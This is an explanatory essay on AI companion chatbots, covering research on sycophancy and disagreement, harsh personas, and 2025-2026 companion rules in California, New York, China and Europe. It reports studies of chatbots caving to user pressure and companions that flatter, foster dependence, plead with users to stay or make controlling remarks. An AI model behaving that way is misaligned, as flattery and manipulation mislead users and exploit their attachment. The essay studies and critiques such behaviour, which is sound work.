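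In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) built a test that scores chatbots separately on substance and care. A simulated user presses a chatbot over five messages, and another model judges whether the chatbot's position follows the evidence and whether the chatbot acknowledges the user's feelings and leaves the decision to them. Under sustained pressure, the eight models tested either gave in or, when told to put accuracy first, became cold and dismissive. Kind disagreement, as shown in the table, would pass on both counts, but telling a model to be blunt doesn't reliably produce it.

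Some ChatGPT users have found that its tone is easy to change. Noshin and colleagues quote one who said that replacing "You are" with "Be" in the personalisation settings made it sound like a robot, like Alexa. Others reported that ChatGPT gave them real pushback when they used instructions they had asked it to write. Users notice a new tone immediately, but they can check whether its stance has changed only on questions where they already know the answer.

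Christian and Mazor had more success without a persona, by letting the model consult a copy of itself that hadn't seen the user's opinion. In the example, the copy would receive only the facts about the savings and the job, not the user's wish to resign. The method greatly reduced sycophancy, although the models sometimes overrode the copy's answer in the user's favour. Because it affects only the position the model takes, a companion could use it and still speak kindly.

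### What disagreement does to people

Even a well-founded objection protects people only if it affects what they do. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 83 students to a chatbot that opposed their view, supported it or gave both sides. The students spent about five minutes discussing with the chatbot whether economic growth can help protect the environment, then continued the discussion with a person who worked for the researchers and followed a script. The last column shows how often the students expressed agreement with that person.

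| Chatbot | Trust in the chatbot (1–7) | Students who changed their opinion | Agreement with the person afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 4.56 | 59% | 31% of exchanges |
| Balanced | 5.49 | 31% | 39% |
| Supporting | 5.17 | 33% | 49% |

The students trusted the opposing chatbot least but were most likely to change their minds after talking to it. Many praised its reasoning. Arguing with it didn't make them noticeably more argumentative with the person. They openly disagreed in 14% of exchanges, compared with 11 to 12% in the other groups.

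The result doesn't show that opposition improves judgement. The question has no agreed answer, and the chatbot opposed whichever view the student held, so it would presumably have argued just as hard against a good decision. The students' opinions also seem to have been loosely held. Nearly a third changed them after hearing both sides, although Song and colleagues counted becoming unsure as a change. With only 27 to 29 students in each group, the difference between the opposing and supporting chatbots could have been due to chance. When students came round to the opposing chatbot's view, it switched sides to keep disagreeing, and two of them called it unreliable for that reason.

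The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to the kind of advice people seek from companions. It compared the sycophantic and neutral chatbots with one that questioned people's views and pointed out flaws in their reasoning. All three had the same instructions about tone, so the comparison isolates stance. People felt less certain of their views after talking to the challenging chatbot than after talking to the sycophantic one, which could be useful before a rash decision. They also felt less understood, found the conversations less helpful and were less inclined to act on the advice, but their emotional well-being was no worse than that of the sycophantic chatbot's users.

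The chatbot was polite in all three experiments, yet people in Sun and Wang's study were more irritated and found more fault when it gave both sides than when it took their side. Insults would probably increase this resistance. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a paper that introduces a test of flattery in language models, cites research finding that people are more likely to take polite advice than harsh, commanding advice. If that also holds for chatbots, the harsh disagreement in the table has the right content, but users are less likely to follow it than a polite version.

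Disparaging remarks from a machine can also affect people who know it is only a machine. In 2019, Aaron Roth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had 40 people play a strategy game against a humanoid robot that either encouraged or belittled them. The belittled players did worse, although both groups improved with practice. The experiment suggests that insults from a machine are not always harmless, but it is weak evidence about lasting harm, because the participants played a game in a laboratory rather than spending months with a companion that knew what they were ashamed of.

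### Arguing with a companion people are attached to

Users of companion apps already face hostile characters they didn't ask for. Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *User-Driven Value Alignment*, studied 77 complaints about discriminatory remarks and interviewed 20 experienced users. Some users saw the companion as a machine, some as a baby that needed teaching, and others as a "cosplayer" whose prejudice belonged to its role. Their attempts to correct it ranged from gentle persuasion to anger.

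Much of the same team then observed such arguments in *How Do Users Negotiate Harmful Value Conflicts with AI Companions?* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026). They asked 22 users to spend a week resolving conflicts based on real complaints, with a browser tool that suggested replies. One companion was both hostile and deeply involved when it forbade the user to go out in certain clothes and added, "do you know how worried I am about you".

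Users sent about 12 messages per conflict on average. Participants found it tiring to keep restating the same boundary, and one said earlier emotional exchanges with an AI had exhausted them. The tool helped participants find words, but the conflicts still took effort. Xiao and colleagues argue that users do nearly all the work of repair. A companion has nothing to lose in a quarrel, and it can apologise on request and then forget what it agreed to.

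Participants gave up on 16 of the 274 conflicts. In most of these, the companion held on to an extreme prejudice or a controlling attitude, and in three its replies became repetitive. Participants judged the other 94% resolved, and the researchers suggested that the companion had adjusted to the users' values without users having to change their own. That is good when the companion has been racist, but a companion that gives way to almost anyone who persists can't protect a user who is wrong. One participant would threaten a simulated boyfriend or husband with a breakup until he backed down, then become affectionate again. The user who wants to resign tonight could use the same tactic.

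These participants knew they were in a study, worked from prepared scenarios and had help with their replies, so ordinary users may win less often. The study also didn't compare people who were attached to a companion with people who weren't. The tiredness it describes is still worth considering before recommending conflict, because a person who depends on a companion may have to choose between defending themselves every evening and losing their main source of comfort.

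### Does unpredictable approval bind people more strongly?

Schiffmann's argument for letting Friend's characters reject people implies that approval means more when users can't count on it. Two older lines of research behind this idea support different claims.

In 1965, the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Darwyn Linder tested whether people prefer someone whose opinion of them improves. Each of 80 female students had a series of short conversations with a woman who worked for the researchers and, after each one, overheard the woman describe her to the experimenter. The descriptions were positive throughout, negative throughout, or changed from one to the other. On a scale from −10 to 10, students gave the woman an average rating of 7.67 when her descriptions changed from negative to positive and 6.42 when they were always positive. The average was 2.52 when the descriptions were always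 negative and 0.87 when they changed from positive to negative.

Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. Even if the result is correct, it concerns approval that improves and then stays, not approval that comes and goes. An unpredictable companion would withdraw approval as well as give it, and the woman whose praise had turned to criticism was the least liked. The students also believed her opinion was sincere. Someone who has switched on a rude persona knows that a setting produced the criticism, which should make winning the companion over less satisfying.

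Research on intermittent reward fits unpredictable approval better. Animals fed after only some of their responses typically keep responding longer once the food stops than animals fed after every response, perhaps partly because they take longer to notice the change. If a companion praises 90% of a user's messages, three replies in a row without praise have a 0.1% chance of occurring (0.1³), so the user will soon suspect that something has changed. If it praises 30%, the chance is about 34% (0.7³), and it would take about 20 such replies in a row to be as surprising.

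Donald Dutton and Susan Painter found some evidence of a similar pattern in human relationships in their 1993 study of 75 women who had left abusive partners. Women whose partners had alternated more sharply between abuse and kindness tended to be more attached to them six months later. But these women had also lived with fear and unequal power, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign anyone to such a relationship. A chatbot user, by contrast, can close the app, choose another persona or ask for a different reply.

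Users can also keep sending messages without being attached to the chatbot, for example because they want praise, are angry, or want to win the argument. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment was strongest with a moderately warm chatbot, but each chatbot's warmth stayed constant, so the trial couldn't test the effect of alternating it. A direct test would compare two companions that praise the same share of a user's work, one for good work and the other at random. If users of the random one felt more distress when they lost access, that would support the worry about intermittent approval.

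### Who turns it on, and who turns it off

In the blind comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues, just over half of people chose the sycophantic chatbot, and the published test statistic implies that at most a quarter chose the challenging one. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say that their choice gave the most objective advice. They already valued what a disagreeable mode is supposed to provide. ChatGPT users who write their own instructions for pushback have likewise already noticed its sycophancy.

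Some people may choose a harsh companion because they are depressed and think they deserve contempt. An insulting character could confirm that belief. They would still look like satisfied customers in the company's data, because they chose the mode and keep using it.

Even people who choose the mode wisely can leave it at the wrong moment. The user in the example might have selected a blunt persona while calm, then switch to one that will approve on the night of the resignation. Knox and colleagues illustrate this conflict with the example of giving a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit, which serves what the smoker wants now but not what they want for themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering users a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough.

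A company could let users commit themselves in advance, for example by asking the companion to question any major decision for 24 hours, whatever they say later. This seems to conflict with Cai and colleagues' condition that users must be able to stop the antagonism at any time. Separating tone from stance removes most of the conflict. The user could end the insults immediately, while the companion kept questioning the decision, kindly, until the 24 hours were over. The user could still close the app and act on the decision, so the commitment would at most delay them.

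### A trial that would settle it

None of the three chatbot experiments with human participants included an insulting chatbot, and none checked whether people made better decisions. A better trial would independently vary the companion's tone (kind or harsh), stance (taking the user's side or judging each plan on its merits) and involvement (seeking a bond or keeping its distance). Researchers would randomly assign the eight resulting versions to adults who already use companions.

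The trial would have to last at least three months, because insults from a new companion are easier to shrug off than insults from one the user has come to rely on. Each week, participants would discuss a real decision with the companion. Independent advisers would rate each participant's plan before and after the conversation, without knowing which version of the companion the participant had. The plans would have to include both good and bad ones. The researchers would also measure separation distress, time spent with other people and whether participants carried out their plans.

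A rough formula gives the number of people needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d*:

people per group ≈ 16 / *d*²

Detecting a small effect of 0.2 takes 400 people per group. Every participant has either a kind or a harsh companion, so 800 people would be enough to compare the two tones, and the same 800 could be used to compare stances and levels of involvement. Finding out whether harshness changes the effect of honest disagreement by 0.2 takes about four times as many people, or 3,200. If a third of participants dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit 4,800.

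The harsh versions would need limits. Researchers could allow mockery of a plan but not of a person's body or identity, exclude people at risk of suicide, and let anyone switch to a kind version immediately without losing their pay. They would still analyse people who switched as part of their original group. Otherwise, the harsh versions would look better because the people they hurt had left.

In a final month, participants could change their companion's settings at any time. The app would record each change and prompt them to report their mood at that moment. Comparing these records with the advisers' ratings would show whether people tend to choose the agreeable version just before their worst decisions.

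## Rules and design changes meant to limit dependence

Since 2025, California, New York and China have adopted rules specifically for AI companions without waiting for such a trial. Most other governments rely on general laws about privacy, consumer protection or AI.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Main duties | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (January 2026) | All users | Say that the chatbot is AI if it could pass for a person; crisis protocol | Injured users, by suing |
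| California, SB 1119 (mostly from July 2027) | Under-18s | Time limits; memory and notifications off by default; measures against flattery, romance and encouraging reliance | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |
| New York, Article 47 (November 2025) | All users | Regular reminders that the companion isn't human; crisis protocol | Attorney general |
| New York, Article 48 (January 2027) | Under-18s | No "unsafe" companion features; age checks | Attorney general |
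| China, interim measures (July 2026) | All users, with extra rules for minors and the elderly | No inducing dependence, obstructing exit or verbal abuse | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
| European Union, AI Act | All users | Say that the chatbot is AI; no seriously harmful manipulation | Mainly national authorities |

### California

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes general assistants. Its main exemption is for bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025).

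Companies must have and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report to the state each year how many referrals they made. These reports won't show whether users contacted the service.

SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, goes much further for children. Legislators named it "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a child's companion chatbot may not, by default, remember earlier conversations or send push notifications. It must also limit the child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming emotions, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, asking for purchases to keep the relationship going, or encouraging the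 child to rely on it for emotional support.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the law's text, a company facing an imminent threat can instead give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including a break reminder every three hours. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacement duties don't start until 1 July 2027. Unless another law covers those six months, companies will have fewer specific duties towards children during that time than they do now.

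Until 2032, the law's independent safety audits apply only to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, which excludes most companion apps. Character.AI's best month of revenue, multiplied by twelve, is about $64 million. Until then, the audits will mostly cover large companies such as OpenAI, which supported the bill. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the state's Chamber of Commerce among the bill's opponents.

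### New York

New York's first companion law, Article 47, is narrower, since it covers only chatbots that remember users and ask about their feelings unprompted. New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, an exemption that may cover ChatGPT. At the start of the day's first conversation and at least every three hours after that, a companion must tell users they aren't communicating with a human, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). Fines go towards suicide prevention, WSHU (2025) reports.

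Article 48, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, uses a much wider definition for minors. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, unless it is limited to a purpose such as customer service and can't discuss anything else. The definition includes general assistants, which are what most young people who seek comfort from AI use.

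New York's law bans twelve kinds of feature for under-18s. A chatbot may not suggest that it is alive or has a personal relationship with the user, express personal opinions, make emotional appeals, flatter, or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings. It also may not use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before. Unlike California's limit on memory, New York's has no exception for information needed for a child's safety, so a chatbot that learned on Monday that a child was self-harming might have to ignore this on Tuesday.

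California requires reasonable measures, whereas New York bans features that produce a forbidden output "at any point". The difference matters because a language model's replies vary. If a model flattered a child in one reply out of 10,000, and New York's children received a million replies a day, 100 of those replies would be forbidden. If a court counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation would total $2.5 million a day. The attorney general may be more lenient, but a cautious company could respond by barring children altogether.

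Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can issue more detailed rules, which would help clarify the boundary.

### The rest of the United States

By LaCasse's count, 12 states had some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, most recently Hawaii. Congress had not passed a comparable law when New York acted. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the best-known proposal, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire.

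In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test chatbots for harm to children. The inquiry set no new rules for how the companies design their products.

The federal government may also try to weaken state rules. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold funding from states with burdensome AI laws, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. The order also calls for Congress to override state AI laws, with an exception for child safety laws. That exception does not cover New York's reminders for adults.

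Most enforcement so far has used older laws, so it is hard to judge the new statutes by their results. For example, Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws.

### China

China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, have the broadest protections for adults. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists bans on "excessively catering to users", inducing emotional dependence, and emotionally manipulating people into decisions that harm them. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation.

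Companies must watch for signs of dependence, display reminders after every two hours of continuous use, and contact a guardian or emergency contact when someone's life is in danger. They may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members. They must also let users copy and delete their chat history and normally warn them before closing a service. These last requirements would have only partly helped Replika users in 2023, because Luka changed their companions without closing the app.

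The maximum fine under China's rules is about $30,000, little more than New York can demand for a single violation. Chinese regulators can also take the stronger step of ordering a company to stop providing the service. App stores must check that the company has completed its safety assessment. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the rules are unlikely to reach providers outside China.

The same article that bans encouraging suicide also bans content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", so companion apps must censor such political content even in conversations where users share private thoughts.

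### Europe

The European Union has no law specifically for companion apps. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on that list, and a regulator would have to link a particular technique to significant harm, which researchers have found difficult even in long surveys. A separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI has applied since August 2026.

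Italy has acted against Replika under privacy law. Its data protection authority issued an order against the app in February 2023 and fined its developer, Luka, €5 million in 2025, finding that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and an effective age check. The authority also opened a new inquiry into how Luka trains its models. Neither the order nor the fine required Luka to make the companion less likely to cause dependence.

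The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act was written mainly for search engines and services where users share content with each other. It can cover an app with user-made characters but may not cover a private conversation with one companion. In February 2026, the government promised to bring all chatbots under the act's duties on illegal content. That change alone would do little to limit dependence, because messages pleading with a user to stay aren't normally illegal.

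### Reminders, time limits and crisis messages

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human can correct a false belief, such as that a character is a real psychiatrist. They are less likely to reduce dependence, because most attached users already know they are talking to a program. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, believing that a reply came from an AI also didn't protect people from the effects of flattering replies. Many users may never see a reminder that appears after three hours, since their sessions are much shorter.

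The health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that such reminders could hurt the people they are meant to protect. Someone who confides in a chatbot because nobody else will listen may be hurt to read during a crisis that nobody is there. The best counterargument is that deception is also harmful and a plain notice before the conversation begins is unlikely to upset many people. Both positions are plausible, and a company could test them by randomly varying when the notice appears.

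Time limits should reduce harms caused by the hours of use themselves, such as lost sleep. But heavy use in the MIT trial may have resulted partly from loneliness, which a limit wouldn't address. Limits are also easy to evade. California's two-hour limit applies to each company separately, so a child can continue on another company's app. After China restricted minors' online gaming in 2019, David Zendle and colleagues analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy play had become less common. Many of the players were presumably adults, so a drop among minors could have been hard to detect.

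Crisis protocols mostly address explicit suicidal thoughts, which Replika already handled much better than eating disorders in Juneja and Lomidze's simulations. SB 243's protocol covers only suicide and self-harm. SB 1119 and New York's Article 48 do cover disordered eating, but only for minors.

### Less warmth, less memory and an easier exit

Several of the new rules would make models do less to encourage users to form a relationship with them, and this remedy has the best evidence. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, colder chatbots led to less attachment with no detectable harm to mental health. However, the participants were adults, and some who said goodbye to the coldest version resented it, so companies should probably aim for chatbots that are friendly but don't claim to love or need the user.

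Turning memory off may protect a child's judgement more than it prevents dependence. Memory barely affected attachment in the same trial, but other experiments found that stored notes can make models much more sycophantic. Turning memory off would also remove some of the history that makes a companion hard to leave.

China's rule on exits directly targets manipulative goodbye messages. These messages keep people talking longer, so complying with the rule would probably shorten conversations that users want to end. Nobody has shown that this reduces dependence, but a ban has almost no downside for users, since they have already decided to leave.

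A companion app could also encourage users to see other people. In the University of British Columbia trial, only texting a person eased loneliness, which suggests that this is good advice. But the researchers arranged the human partner, and a suggestion to call a friend may achieve little for someone who has no friend or is afraid to call one.

### What the companies have changed

Character.AI made the most drastic change when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s. It had earlier tried milder measures, including a notice after an hour of use. A ban removes a child's attachment to that product, but children can move to a general assistant or an app that doesn't check ages.

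OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025 and parental controls a month later. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests and estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment. On a set of difficult test conversations, its updated model responded as the company wanted 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version of GPT-5. However, OpenAI itself decided what counted as emotional reliance and as a good reply, and the test didn't measure whether users became less dependent.

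A better measure would be how people are doing months later. Companies train models on thumbs-up ratings or continued conversation because these signals are immediate and free to collect, whereas well-being changes slowly and for many reasons. A large company could still measure it by comparing two versions of a model. About 4,400 people in each group would be enough, by the formula 16/*d*², to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, the size of the small disadvantage that Kirk and colleagues found for emotional conversations. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so it has enough potential participants. The company would have to ask them for consent, follow them for months and be willing to reject the version people enjoy more if it leaves them worse off.

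### Do any of the rules reach disagreeable modes?

China's rules restrict disagreeable modes most clearly, because they forbid verbal abuse that damages a user's dignity and mental health. A Chinese version of Bad Rudi would be legally risky even if adults had asked for his insults. The rules also forbid excessive catering to users, so companions must avoid flattery too.

In New York, a persona that tells a 15-year-old their plan is stupid may break the ban on chatbots expressing personal opinions, and a "Loyal Best Bro" persona would imply a relationship. California's rules don't mention insults, but they require companies to assess whether a chatbot could cause a child severe emotional harm, which should cover a bully persona. Neither state restricts chatbot insults for adults who ask for them.

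The rules are weaker on agreement that comes without praise. California's text covers "excessive praise or flattery", so a harsh companion could endorse a teenager's plan to quit a job tonight, by calling them a coward for not doing it, and still comply with that clause. New York also bans "sycophancy" but doesn't define it. If the attorney general defines it as supporting a user's view against the evidence, the ban would cover the harsh companion too.

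### Age checks and the comfort that bans remove

To give adults a full companion, companies first have to find out who is an adult. They can't rely on store ratings, since Rijo reports that 60% of the 4,346 companion apps Deepsee.io examined had ratings open to minors. In New York, a company must offer at least one age-check method that doesn't require a government document or that keeps the user anonymous, and it must delete the data immediately. In California, it can use an age signal from the phone's operating system or treat everyone as a child. These safeguards are sensible, but adults have to trust companies to follow them, and some apps don't encrypt users' data.

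Bans can also take emotional support away from some teenagers who have no adult they can safely tell about abuse at home or about being gay. SB 1119 expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse and bullying, which answers part of this objection. New York's ban on unprompted questions about feelings is harder to defend, because a chatbot that detects a child's despair might not be allowed to ask about it.

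### How far to restrict adults

Adults have a strong claim to choose their own company, and they are free to form attachments even to people who are bad for them. A widower who enjoys talking to Replika in the evening might reasonably resent a regulator who thinks he should be socializing with people instead. The trials also haven't shown that companion apps seriously harm the average user.

Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compares the American and Chinese approaches in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), based on a draft of China's rules. According to Xin, American law leaves the form of the relationship to the user and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and regulates the relationship itself. The American laws of 2026 have moved towards the Chinese approach for children, but the contrast still holds for adults.

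The best reply to the argument from choice is that some designs interfere with users' choices. A companion that claims to need its user, or hides the option to leave, gives the user no benefit that an honest one couldn't. The widower could still keep his companion if these tactics were forbidden. A ban on "excessive catering" is more intrusive, because an official has to decide how much a companion may agree with an adult.

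Adults also differ in how much protection they need. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) criticise China's rules for defining vulnerable groups too narrowly and propose taking mental state into account. This would fit the evidence better than using age alone, since a depressed 30-year-old may be at more risk than a contented pensioner. But to apply such a rule, a company would have to judge its users' mental health from their private conversations. A more modest approach would be to give every adult the safer default settings, such as no unprompted messages and ending the conversation when the user says goodbye, and let them change these without explaining why.
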